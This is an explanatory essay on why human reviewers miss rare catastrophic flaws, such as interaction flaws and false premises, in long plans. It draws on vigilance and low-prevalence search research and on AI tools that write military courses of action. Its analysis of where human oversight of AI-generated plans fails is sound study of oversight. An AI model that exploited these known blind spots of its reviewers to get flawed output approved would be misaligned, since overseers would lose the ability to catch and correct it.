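# Catastrophic flaws in complex plans that human reviewers may fail to detect

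## What a plan reviewer has to find

In plan review, someone with the authority to approve, change or send back a proposed set of steps reads it before anyone carries it out. Commanders review campaigns this way, hospitals review treatment plans and engineers review shutdown procedures. Missing a flaw in a long plan can be disastrous, as can missing a weapon in an X-ray image. The two problems differ because a screener knows what guns look like and the gun is in the picture, while a forty-step plan can end in disaster even though no single step in it is wrong.

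The comparison matters because much of the research on missing rare things comes from tasks like the screener's. Psychologists call the subject vigilance, which means staying alert over long periods for rare signals. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, its systematic study began in the Second World War with British airborne radar observers, who searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were trained and motivated, but they missed more radar blips the longer they had been on watch. It is an open question how far such findings apply to someone who has to reason about a plan.

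### The screener's task

An airport screener looks at an X-ray image of a bag and decides whether to let the bag through. CASRA (2020), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes this work as visual search plus a decision. There are few categories of prohibited items (guns, knives, improvised explosives, self-defence sprays), but the shapes within each category vary widely.

Because the categories are fixed, researchers can test screeners' knowledge of them fairly directly. *Measuring visual abilities and visual knowledge of aviation security screeners* describes a test built from international lists of prohibited items. The items are placed in the bag so that their shapes are fairly easy to see, and the screener has ten seconds per image. When screeners fail to recognise a weapon under those conditions, it is mostly because they don't know what it looks like. A companion test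 measures visual processing instead, by rotating the objects or laying other things over them to make them harder to recognise.

### An invented campaign

In a hypothetical example, a military staff proposes a 40-step air campaign against a nuclear-armed state, in a war that both sides have so far kept conventional. Step 9 disables a long-range radar because the opponent uses it to track the attacker's satellites. Step 17 jams a communications satellite that carries orders to the opponent's air force. Step 31 moves attack submarines forward to protect a convoy. Each step is lawful and useful.

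The opponent's radar also warns of incoming nuclear missiles, its satellite also carries orders to its nuclear forces, and the attack submarines are now close to the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles. To officers in the opponent's capital, the three moves together therefore look like the start of a strike on its nuclear forces.

Analysts of nuclear strategy take this mechanism seriously. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes radars, satellites and communication systems that serve both nuclear and non-nuclear purposes. It also notes that a state may be unable to tell whether an enemy is hunting its attack submarines or its missile submarines. A state that fears for its deterrent might disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or, in extreme circumstances, use nuclear weapons first. *Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge, 2017) likewise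 argues that China might turn to limited nuclear use if it believed that conventional attacks on its missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems threatened the survival of its nuclear forces. These arguments rest on known forces and stated fears, because no war between such powers has tested them.

### Where the two tasks part

A screener has a list of targets before the shift begins. Vigilance research includes this in its definition of a signal, which the National Academies' chapter calls "a predesignated stimulus event". No list contains "a radar, a satellite and some submarines that jointly resemble a nuclear first strike". A plan reviewer should use a checklist of past failures, but has to think of a new kind of failure before looking for an instance of it.

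The gun is also physically there. Another object may cover it, or it may lie at an awkward angle, but everything the screener needs is in the image or in their memory. Much of what makes the invented campaign dangerous lies outside its forty steps, in how the opponent's warning system is wired and what the opponent's officers fear, so a reviewer could read every step carefully and still lack the information needed to recognize the danger.

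The flaw in the campaign lies in the combination of steps 9, 17 and 31, each of which is fine on its own. A plan with forty steps contains 780 pairs of steps and 9,880 groups of three, and a reviewer who reads it from top to bottom never inspects most of them.

Baggage screeners get faster and clearer feedback than an officer reviewing a campaign plan. When a screener suspects a bag, someone can open it within minutes. Many airports also project prerecorded images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and log whether the screener caught each one, so an employer can measure a screener's performance. An officer who rejects the campaign never finds out what it would have caused. Approving it reveals nothing until the campaign runs, and perhaps little even then, because a calm response from the opponent might mean that the plan was safe or that everyone was lucky.

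The last difference is time. In rush hours a screener has about four seconds per bag, whereas a reviewer may have an afternoon for a long plan. This partly favours the reviewer, who can look things up, question the staff and come back to a doubt. But reviewers also make far fewer judgements, so they have less chance to build up practice and a track record. A screener at full speed makes several hundred judgements in an hour, and some commanders will review fewer campaigns than that in a career.

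Plan checking can closely resemble screening, depending on the kind of flaw the reviewer is looking for. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities? (2026)* considers a flight-planning tool whose operator only has to confirm that the software calculated a route correctly from known fuel, weight and weather. The tool's logic is transparent, and the same inputs always give the same route. The paper contrasts this with software that recommends targets, whose users must also recognise when the system is operating outside the conditions its makers expected.

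### Four kinds of flaw

A *local error* is a flaw that a reader can see by reading a single step alone. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports an American general's statement that some AI-generated plans did not use the right sensor for the weather. In the invented campaign, step 22 might send a drone with an optical camera to photograph a target under forecast heavy cloud. Of the flaws in a plan, local errors are the most like a gun in a bag, because each has a location and reviewers can list many of them on a checklist in advance.

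An *interaction flaw* is harm that two or more steps cause together, though each is acceptable alone. Steps 9, 17 and 31 form one. To find it, the reviewer has to keep steps from different pages in mind at once and work out their combined effect.

*Downstream harm* is harm that the plan causes later, through the responses of people, systems or opponents. Suppose the opponent responds to the campaign by moving its mobile missiles out of their bases, purely to protect them. Acton and colleagues warn that Washington could mistake such a dispersal for preparation to launch and escalate in response. The damage then comes two moves after anything written in the plan. A single step or an interaction flaw can start such a chain, so the categories overlap. Separating them is still useful because reviewers have to compare steps with one another to find interaction flaws, but forecast reactions to find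 downstream harm.

A *false premise* is a wrong belief about the world that the plan depends on and that a reader cannot discover from the plan's text. If the staff sincerely believes that the radar in step 9 only tracks satellites, the reviewer can compare every step with every other, carefully forecast the opponent's reaction, and still get the wrong answer. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes how such a belief could arise. An AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from a military exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose an urgent response. Along the way, the exercise label is lost. The officer at the end sees three documents that agree because they all derive from the same invented event, so checking them against each other would only make the officer more confident.

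An omitted step can produce any of the four:

- Nobody wrote in a refuelling stop, so one bomber's route is longer than its fuel allows (a local error).
- No step holds missile fire while friendly aircraft cross the same corridor (an interaction flaw).
- No message tells the opponent what the submarines are for (downstream harm).
- No reconnaissance flight replaces a photograph that is months out of date (a false premise).

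Omissions are awkward for a reviewer because there is no sentence to stop at.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics for yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, explain it with a commuter who looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to drive or cycle. If it rains, driving is a *hit* and cycling is a *miss*. If it stays dry, driving is a *false alarm* and cycling is a *correct rejection*. For a plan reviewer, a hit is stopping a flawed plan, a miss is approving one, and a false alarm is stopping a sound one.

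Three quantities determine how often each outcome occurs. The *base rate* is the share of plans that contain a flaw. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer can tell flawed plans from sound ones. If every plan is scored by how suspicious it looks to the reviewer, the scores of sound plans scatter around a low average and those of flawed plans around a higher one. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, in units of the scatter. The *criterion* is the score at which the reviewer stops a plan. If the two groups' scores overlap, lowering the criterion to catch more flaws also stops more sound plans.

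Lynn and colleagues give the expected value of any criterion as

α·h·P(hit) + α·m·P(miss) + (1 − α)·a·P(false alarm) + (1 − α)·j·P(correct rejection)

where α is the base rate, h and j are the payoffs of the two right answers, and m and a are the payoffs of the two wrong ones. The value is highest for a reviewer who stops a plan whenever the evidence is at least (1 − α)(j − a) / α(h − m) times as likely to come from a flawed plan as from a sound one. When flaws are rare this ratio is large, so the reviewer should demand strong evidence. When a miss is catastrophic the ratio is small, and slight evidence should do.

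An example with invented numbers shows how strongly these two pressures conflict. A reviewer with a d′ of 2, which is good but fallible, checks 1,000 plans, ten of them flawed. If the suspicion scores of the flawed and sound plans follow bell curves of equal width, the average results are as follows.

| Criterion | Flawed plans stopped (of 10) | Flawed plans approved | Sound plans stopped (of 990) |
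|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the two averages | 8.4 | 1.6 | 157 |
| Best if a miss and a false alarm cost the same | 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| Best if a miss costs 1,000 times as much | 9.8 | 0.2 | 556 |

The reviewer is equally able in all three rows. A reviewer who considers wrongly delaying a plan as bad as wrongly approving one will do best by approving nearly everything, including nine of the ten flawed plans. If the reviewer instead gives catastrophe its due weight, they will send back more than half of the sound plans, and a busy headquarters probably wouldn't tolerate that for long.

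A count of caught flaws is not enough to judge a reviewer. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that the share of targets caught can fall because sensitivity has dropped or because the observer has become more cautious about reporting. False alarms distinguish the two cases because they rise when sensitivity drops and fall when the observer becomes more cautious. The two cases also need different remedies, since telling a reviewer to be stricter changes only the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a flaw. If the reviewer cannot tell plans with a certain flaw from plans without it, their sensitivity (d′) to that flaw is zero, and being stricter only makes them reject flawed and sound plans at the same higher rate.

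*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. The theory fits plan review less well, because a radar observer sees the evidence on a screen, whereas a plan reviewer has to produce much of it by asking questions. If a question never occurs to the reviewer, the evidence it would have produced is missing. The same reviewer may also have a high d′ for local errors and a d′ near zero for interaction flaws, so a single score would hide the weakness that matters most.

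### Approving plans that are nearly always sound

Armed forces are now putting officers in this position. A *course of action* (COA) is one candidate plan offered to a commander, and AI tools have begun to write them. The US Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental system that aims to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Another US project, Agent Network, began in June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its AI agents scan intelligence and give commanders options "within seconds", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. CDAO, the department's digital and AI office, gives the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill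 chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The number of decisions is already large. Stanley (2026), who heads CDAO, told Congress that AI-enabled systems had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks.

Most of these tools' plans may well be sound. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in one Air Force experiment, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. According to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, viable meant roughly that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and force composition, so the figure does not estimate how many plans would provoke an opponent. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists courses of action that result in unintended escalation among the possible failures of such software. A tool that gets fuel, timing and routes right also removes many of the local errors, which reviewers are best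 placed to catch. The officer would then have fewer flaws to find, but a larger share of them would be of the harder kinds.

Suppose one plan in a thousand hides a catastrophic flaw and an officer reviews ten plans a day. The officer will meet a flawed plan about once every hundred days, without warning, and on the other days approving every plan is correct. Rarity also makes flaws harder to detect, since observers in vigilance experiments detect signals less accurately when the signals are less frequent.

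In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that whether people catch errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adds a condition about time, using the term "meaningful human deliberation" for an operator's capacity to critically assess and compare AI-generated courses of action, with enough time and an awareness of the system's limits. An officer with full authority to reject the invented campaign may still lack that capacity if the options arrive in seconds and the decision is due a few minutes later.

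## How people miss rare targets they could recognise

An officer who meets one flawed plan in a hundred days might miss it because they have been reading for too long that day, or because all the sound plans before it have led them to expect another sound one. Psychologists treat these as separate effects. The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection as time on a monitoring task grows. The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, however long the observer has been working. The two are easy to confuse because many monitoring jobs involve long hours and few targets. The usual experiments also differ. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments watch for fleeting signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. A written plan is more like the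 medical image in that respect.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British radar operators were missing submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed to imitate the sweep of a radar. A pointer moved round a plain white background in regular steps, and observers had to report the rare occasions when it made a double jump. Although the signal stayed the same and the observers knew what it looked like, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly.

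*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the 75 years of research that followed, reproduces curves from three laboratories, each with about 30 signals an hour. In one, observers caught about 85% of signals at the start and about 75% by the end. In the other two, the rate fell from around 70% to just above 50%. Mackworth found that he could reduce or remove the decline by telling observers how well they were doing, giving them a half-hour break, or interrupting them with a telephone call, but that urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

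Researchers soon asked whether tired observers become less sensitive to signals or only demand more evidence before reporting one. Two teams applied signal detection theory in 1963 and got opposite answers. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious but no less sensitive. Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell, even in a version of the test where observers had to choose between alternatives, so caution could not affect the result.

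In 1979 Raja Parasuraman tried to reconcile such results by arguing that sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, for example to judge whether a tone was slightly louder than usual. In his experiment on sounds, observers became more cautious in every condition but lost sensitivity only in the one that combined these two demands. However, a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity declined in a much wider range of tasks.

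The question is still open, partly because many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms. A stricter criterion should reduce false alarms, but Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that a rate already near zero can barely fall, so a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity. Observers may also stop attending for a while. If someone who catches 80% of signals with 10% false alarms daydreams through a quarter of the watch, their averages drop to 60% and 7.5%. Under the standard formulas, d′ would fall from 2.1 to 1.7 and the criterion would become stricter, although neither changed while they were paying attention.

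The decline has two main kinds of explanation. According to resource theories, monitoring is hard work that uses up mental capacity faster than the observer can restore it. According to others, monitoring is so dull that the mind wanders. Parasuraman's finding about high event rates fits the first kind, since more events per minute should use up more capacity. The telephone call fits the second, because answering a phone is a change of activity but not much of a rest. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline, which either kind of theory could explain. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that the field still has no unified theory.

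Either mechanism could affect an officer late in a long shift. But the losses of sensitivity in Parasuraman's analysis came from tasks with an event at least every 2.5 seconds, which is much faster than anyone reviews plans. The effect of rarity is harder to dismiss, because it appears even when people can take as long as they like.

### Rare targets that stay on the screen

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. They almost never mistook a harmless object for a target (the false-alarm rate was 0.03%), so most of the misses were unlikely to come from confusion about what a target looked like.

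Wolfe and colleagues attributed the misses to people giving up too soon. After a long run of empty images, searchers answered "no" faster and faster, until they were stopping in less time than it takes, on average, to find a target. Stopping early makes some sense. Suppose a first look at an image would reveal half of all targets, and it has revealed nothing. If half of the images contain a target, there is still a one-in-three chance that this one does. If only 1% do, the chance is about one in 200, and a second look will almost certainly reveal nothing. Eye-tracking studies also support the explanation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer.

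Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that people might be seeing the rare target, but only after pressing the "no" key out of habit. They asked 20 people to look for tools among photographs of toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half of the participants could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, after corrections |
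|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Nearly all the corrections (94%) turned a miss into a hit. The remaining difference between 4% and 10% was not statistically reliable, but with ten people in the group, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

Hasty key presses explain only some of the misses. When Wolfe's group gave the same chance to correct responses to people searching X-ray images of packed luggage, where objects overlap and are harder to identify, people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forcing people to respond more slowly among several remedies that the group tried without success.

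The luggage images also produced enough false alarms for the researchers to separate sensitivity from criterion. As targets became rarer, misses rose and false alarms fell, while sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. At low prevalence, observers' criteria were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, and the difference in sensitivity was indistinguishable from zero. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished.

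This pattern does not establish why searchers miss more targets when targets are rare. In Fleck and Mitroff's group without a correction key, false alarm rates were 0.70%, 0.22% and 0.06% as tools became rarer. Combined with the miss rates in the table, those figures give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels. This looks like a pure criterion shift, in which searchers demand stronger evidence before reporting a tool, although each estimate rests on only a handful of false alarms. Yet the correction key removed most of the extra misses, so in that task they came largely from people pressing a key before they had finished deciding.

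Caruso and colleagues describe a leading model with two thresholds, one for how much evidence makes an item a target and one for how long to search before giving up. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, add a time limit for each item, after which searchers move on even if they haven't worked out what it is. This would explain why people miss more targets defined by a category, such as "any animal", than specific ones, such as "this shoe", especially when they are looking for both. It takes longer to establish that an object belongs to a broad category, so searchers reach the time limit more often. Many flaws in plans are defined by broad categories, such as "anything an opponent could mistake for a first strike", which is much wider than "any animal".

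### Trained screeners and radiologists

Professionals show the effect too. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin reports an experiment in which newly trained airport screeners worked through five sets of images. Banned objects were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners did better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth, when such objects were rare again. Practice may have contributed, but the screeners had also become more willing to report a banned object than they were in the first three sets.

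The most realistic test comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer stayed rare, rising only from about 0.3% to about 1% of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, and the six missed 12% in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

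The radiologists could evidently recognise most of what they had missed. The selection included many difficult cases, as Jeremy Wolfe explained in WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare*, so the 30% is not their normal miss rate. Prevalence was also not the only difference in the comparison, because the readers in the session knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that, if anything, this should have made them less careful.

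A stricter criterion seems to explain only part of the gap. The radiologists flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory session and 20% in the clinic. If only the criterion had changed, this difference would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%. The rest could come from shorter searches or other differences between clinic and laboratory. It could also be chance, since there were only 50 cancers and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

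### Rare kinds of target

People who regularly find common targets may still miss rare ones. In a 2005 study, Wolfe and colleagues mixed targets of different frequencies in one task. People missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of a rarer kind and 52% of the rarest.

Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined much lower frequencies with data from Airport Scanner, a phone game. Players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for contraband ranging from water bottles to dynamite (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Across millions of trials, detection followed the logarithm of how often an item appeared, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. Frequency accounted for 92% of the variation in detection between items. Players may also have known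 the rarest items less well because they had seen so few of them, so the result could reflect both a stricter criterion for reporting an item and poorer knowledge of the items.

The same combination is plausible in plan review. An officer might catch an unsuitable sensor or a forgotten refuelling stop every week. If the officer behaves like the people in these experiments, catching those errors would do little to help them notice three steps that together resemble a nuclear attack.

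### What happens without feedback

In many of the experiments, the computer told people after every image whether they had been right. Plan reviewers don't usually get such immediate feedback, so the effect could be weaker for them. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback made the criterion shift considerably larger, presumably because it kept confirming that "no" was the correct answer. When people judged whether two unfamiliar faces matched, or watched for hazards on the road, they became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they received feedback.

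Without feedback, people can instead broaden what they count as a target when targets become rarer. This happened in experiments where people sorted ambiguous items into categories one at a time. A plan reviewer who rarely sees serious flaws and gets no feedback might start to object to trivial things.

A reviewer who seldom learns how plans turn out may therefore be less prone to the low-prevalence effect than a laboratory volunteer. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and their uncorrected group still missed 31% of the rare tools. They had told everyone at the start of each set of images whether tools would be common or rare. Expecting targets to be rare may be enough to cause the effect, and an officer can get that expectation from a briefing that says a planning tool's output is nearly always viable.

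### When missing is the best policy

The fact that people miss more rare targets doesn't show that they are making a mistake. For an observer with limited sensitivity, it can be the best strategy. To see why, give sound items an average suspicion score of 0 and flawed ones an average of d′, with bell curves of width 1 around each. A score of x is then exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one. The observer should stop an item when this ratio exceeds the odds against a flaw, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. Solving for x gives the best criterion:

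x = d′/2 + (1/d′) · ln[((1 − α)/α) · (F/M)]

Here α is again the base rate, and F and M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. With d′ = 2, the formula gives these results:

| Base rate | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best criterion | Flawed items missed | Sound items stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 2.1 | 54% | 2% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
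| 1% | 99 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |

Only the base rate changes across the first three rows, and the miss rate rises from 16% to 90%. The policy in the third row produces about 9.5 errors per 1,000 items, compared with ten if every item were approved unread. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, reviewing such items is hardly worth the effort.

In the last row, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. This exactly offsets the odds of 99 to 1 against a flaw, so the best criterion is the same as at a base rate of 50%. An observer who weighs the two errors this way but still misses more targets because they are rare is making a mistake by their own standards. Evans and colleagues similarly note that caution about reporting rare things is usually sensible, but may not be when the rare thing is a cancer.

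People seem to adjust their criteria only partly to how bad each kind of error is. Fleck and Mitroff asked their volunteers to treat the tools as dangerous items that they must not miss. Yet in the uncorrected group, misses and false alarms at 2% prevalence were about what the formula would give for someone who considered a false alarm three times as bad as a miss. This is weak evidence of what the volunteers valued, because many of their misses were slips that they would have corrected if they could. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards for finding rare targets improved detection, but prevalence still mattered more than reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) also found that motivation can shrink the effect.

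For the officer with one catastrophic plan in a thousand, rarity is cancelled out if approving that plan is 999 times as bad as delaying a sound one. Few people would hesitate to delay 999 sound plans by a day to prevent a nuclear war, so the officer should not demand more evidence merely because disasters are rare. With a d′ of 2, though, an officer who holds the criterion steady will send back about one sound plan in six and still approve about one catastrophic plan in six.

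## Whether vigilance declines when the task requires thought

An observer can see a submarine on radar, a gun in luggage or a tumour on a mammogram, but a plan reviewer usually has to find a flaw by reasoning. Psychologists' *cognitive vigilance tasks* are a little closer to plan review, because an item's meaning or the result of a calculation, rather than its appearance, makes it a target. In one task, people watch a stream of digit pairs and report every pair that has one odd and one even digit. The digits are large and clear, so people who miss a target have probably seen the digits but not worked out that they should report them.

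For decades, researchers have gotten contradictory answers about whether detection declines over time in tasks that require thought. If it doesn't, the vigilance decrement might be mainly a problem of perception, and plan reviewers could worry less about it.

### Forty years of digits

The idea that harder tasks might keep people alert is older than the digit experiments. In the early 1960s, Jack Adams and his colleagues had people watch displays with 6 to 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment. According to the National Academies chapter, detection declined little or not at all over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. Around the same time, Harry Jerison had observers watch three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal onward.

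In 1984 Joel Warm and colleagues varied how much thinking the task required. Under their simple rule, a pair of digits was a target if they differed by no more than one. Under their complex rule, the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, so 3 and 4 still counted but 8 and 9 did not. Detection fell over time under the simple rule, as it had with Mackworth's clock, but gradually rose under the complex rule. Warm's group thought people had become more motivated as they went on and had put in more effort.

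In 1987, Michel Loeb and colleagues largely failed to reproduce the rise. They found that extra mental demand helped only up to a rather low level, beyond which performance got worse and the decline returned. A 1995 meta-analysis of vigilance experiments by Judi See and colleagues, which compared sensory tasks with cognitive ones, suggested that the rise occurs only under very particular conditions. The rise may therefore not occur in plan review, even though that task is complex.

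*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley) calls the results of this research "wildly inconsistent". Some teams found no decline and others a modest one. The largest drop was in a 2019 study by Victoria Claypoole and colleagues, which used a rule much like Warm's simple one. The share of targets that people caught fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. The rarity of targets may explain part of the difference, since at most 2% of Claypoole's pairs were targets, compared with up to 10% of Warm's.

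Some of the tasks were also poor tests. Signal detection theory assumes that evidence comes in degrees, but anyone with time to look can tell that 3 and 4 differ by one. Errors in such a task are mostly slips or guesses, so d′ can fall even when people are as able as ever to tell targets from non-targets. Other tasks that researchers called cognitive were partly tests of eyesight. In one, people watched for lower-case letters among capitals, and performance declined more when the letters appeared away from the centre of vision or among distracting letters.

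Practice also affects whether vigilance declines. In 1981 Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could do a task more or less automatically. Detection on that task then stayed steady throughout a watch, but it declined on tasks that still took deliberate effort. An experienced officer may learn to check fuel calculations automatically, but can hardly learn to detect a kind of flaw they have never seen that way.

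### Four numbers every 1.5 seconds

Gyles and colleagues designed a task in which the evidence was not all-or-nothing and success did not depend on eyesight. They asked online participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers monitoring a network. Every 1.5 seconds a new set of four three-digit numbers appeared, each showing the activity on one server. In normal sets the numbers came from a bell curve with an average of 490, and in malicious sets from one with an average of 510. Both curves had a standard deviation of 20, so a single number was weak evidence and participants did best by estimating the average of all four. They pressed the space bar if they thought the activity was malicious and did nothing otherwise. One set in five was malicious. After a practice round with feedback, participants kept watch for 12 minutes without feedback.

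The researchers excluded 20 people who could barely tell the two kinds of set apart, which left 180. Between the first four minutes and the last four, the share of malicious sets that people caught fell by 1.0 percentage point and the false alarm rate fell by 0.8 points. Both changes were too small to distinguish from zero, so response rates alone showed no vigilance decrement.

The steady averages concealed several changes. Gyles and colleagues assumed that a person is either attending to a given set or lapsing, and wrote the probability of a "yes" as

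(1 − φ)·Φ((R − κ)/τ) + φ·π

R is the true average of the four numbers, κ is the cutoff above which the person says "yes", and τ is the typical size of the random error in their estimate of R. The function Φ uses the bell curve to turn the distance between R and κ into a probability. The person lapses with probability φ, and then guesses "yes" with probability π regardless of the numbers. Poor estimates and lapses show up differently in the data because poor estimates cause mistakes mainly when the average is close to the cutoff, whereas lapses cause them just as often when the answer is obvious.

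| | First four minutes | Last four minutes | Effect on hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement noise (τ) | 8.7 | 8.0 | up 1.0 point |
| Lapse rate (φ) | 5% | 7% | down 1.4 points, together with the guess rate |
| "Yes" guesses during lapses (π) | 70% | 56% | (included above) |

Smaller judgement noise helped people catch malicious sets, while more lapses and a lower rate of "yes" guesses made them catch fewer. The 9% drop in noise made people only slightly better at telling the sets apart, because the average of four such numbers already varies with a standard deviation of 10, and people's estimation errors add to that. Combining the two gives a d′ of about 1.51 at the start and 1.56 at the end. The lapses lowered the catch rate only a little, because people who weren't attending still said "yes" more often than not. Someone who catches 80% of malicious sets while attending would catch 79.5%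 overall with the early lapse and guess rates, and 78.3% with the late ones. The effects only partly cancelled out, because the lower noise and the changes in lapses and guesses both slightly reduced false alarms.

These results fit poorly with the theory that monitoring uses up mental capacity. People rated the mental effort at 80 out of 100 on average, yet they became no worse at the task when they were attending. They may have improved, through practice or by learning to take in more of the four numbers. The evidence for that improvement is fairly weak, since the effect largely disappeared when the researchers compared the two six-minute halves of the watch. The evidence that lapses became more frequent held up in both comparisons and fits the view that people's minds wander.

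People also did not become more reluctant to say "yes", although that is the most common change in visual vigilance tasks. Gyles and colleagues suggest that participants could keep their standard steady because it was a number. The instructions said that malicious activity usually produced values above 500. A written threshold, such as a minimum fuel reserve, might likewise help a plan reviewer keep a steady standard, but nobody can write down a comparable number for how provocative a plan is.

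Gyles and colleagues used a short watch of twelve minutes and a high target rate of 20%. Grier et al. (2003) put the usual laboratory rate at 2% to 5% and note that it may be lower in real work. Frequent targets can't fully explain the Gyles result, because the same laboratory had found a clear decline in a visual task with 20% targets. But Claypoole's 35-point drop came from a task with much rarer targets, so the Gyles result doesn't rule out a steep decline when people look for something rare.

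A small rise in lapses could also do more harm in plan review than it did here. Each set of numbers stood alone, so a lapse spoiled only one judgement. To notice the danger in the invented campaign, a reader has to take in steps 9, 17 and 31 and connect them. Suppose the reader's mind has a 5% chance of wandering during each step, independently of the others, and they never reread. They will take in all three steps 86% of the time. If the chance of wandering rises to 7%, that figure drops to 80%, while the chance of taking in a single step drops only from 95% to 93%.

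### When rare targets widen the category

People searching for guns or tumours become more reluctant to report them as they become rarer. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite when people had to decide how to categorise something. In the simplest experiment, people judged whether coloured dots were blue. As the researchers reduced the share of blue dots from half to 6%, people began to call some purple dots blue. This happened even when the researchers told people in advance that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to be consistent. Making blue dots more common had the reverse effect.

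The last of Levari and colleagues' seven experiments comes closest to plan review. In it, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for studies on human volunteers. The proposals averaged about 25 words, and students could take as long as they liked over each. The researchers had used ratings from other people to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reaction.

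For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell in stages from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start. Students who saw a constant mix did not change how often they rejected them.

This widening and the low-prevalence effect shift the criterion in opposite directions. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback. They analysed 51 people who each judged dots twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without, while the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. Once blue dots were rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more dots blue if they didn't. Their d′ hardly changed in either case.

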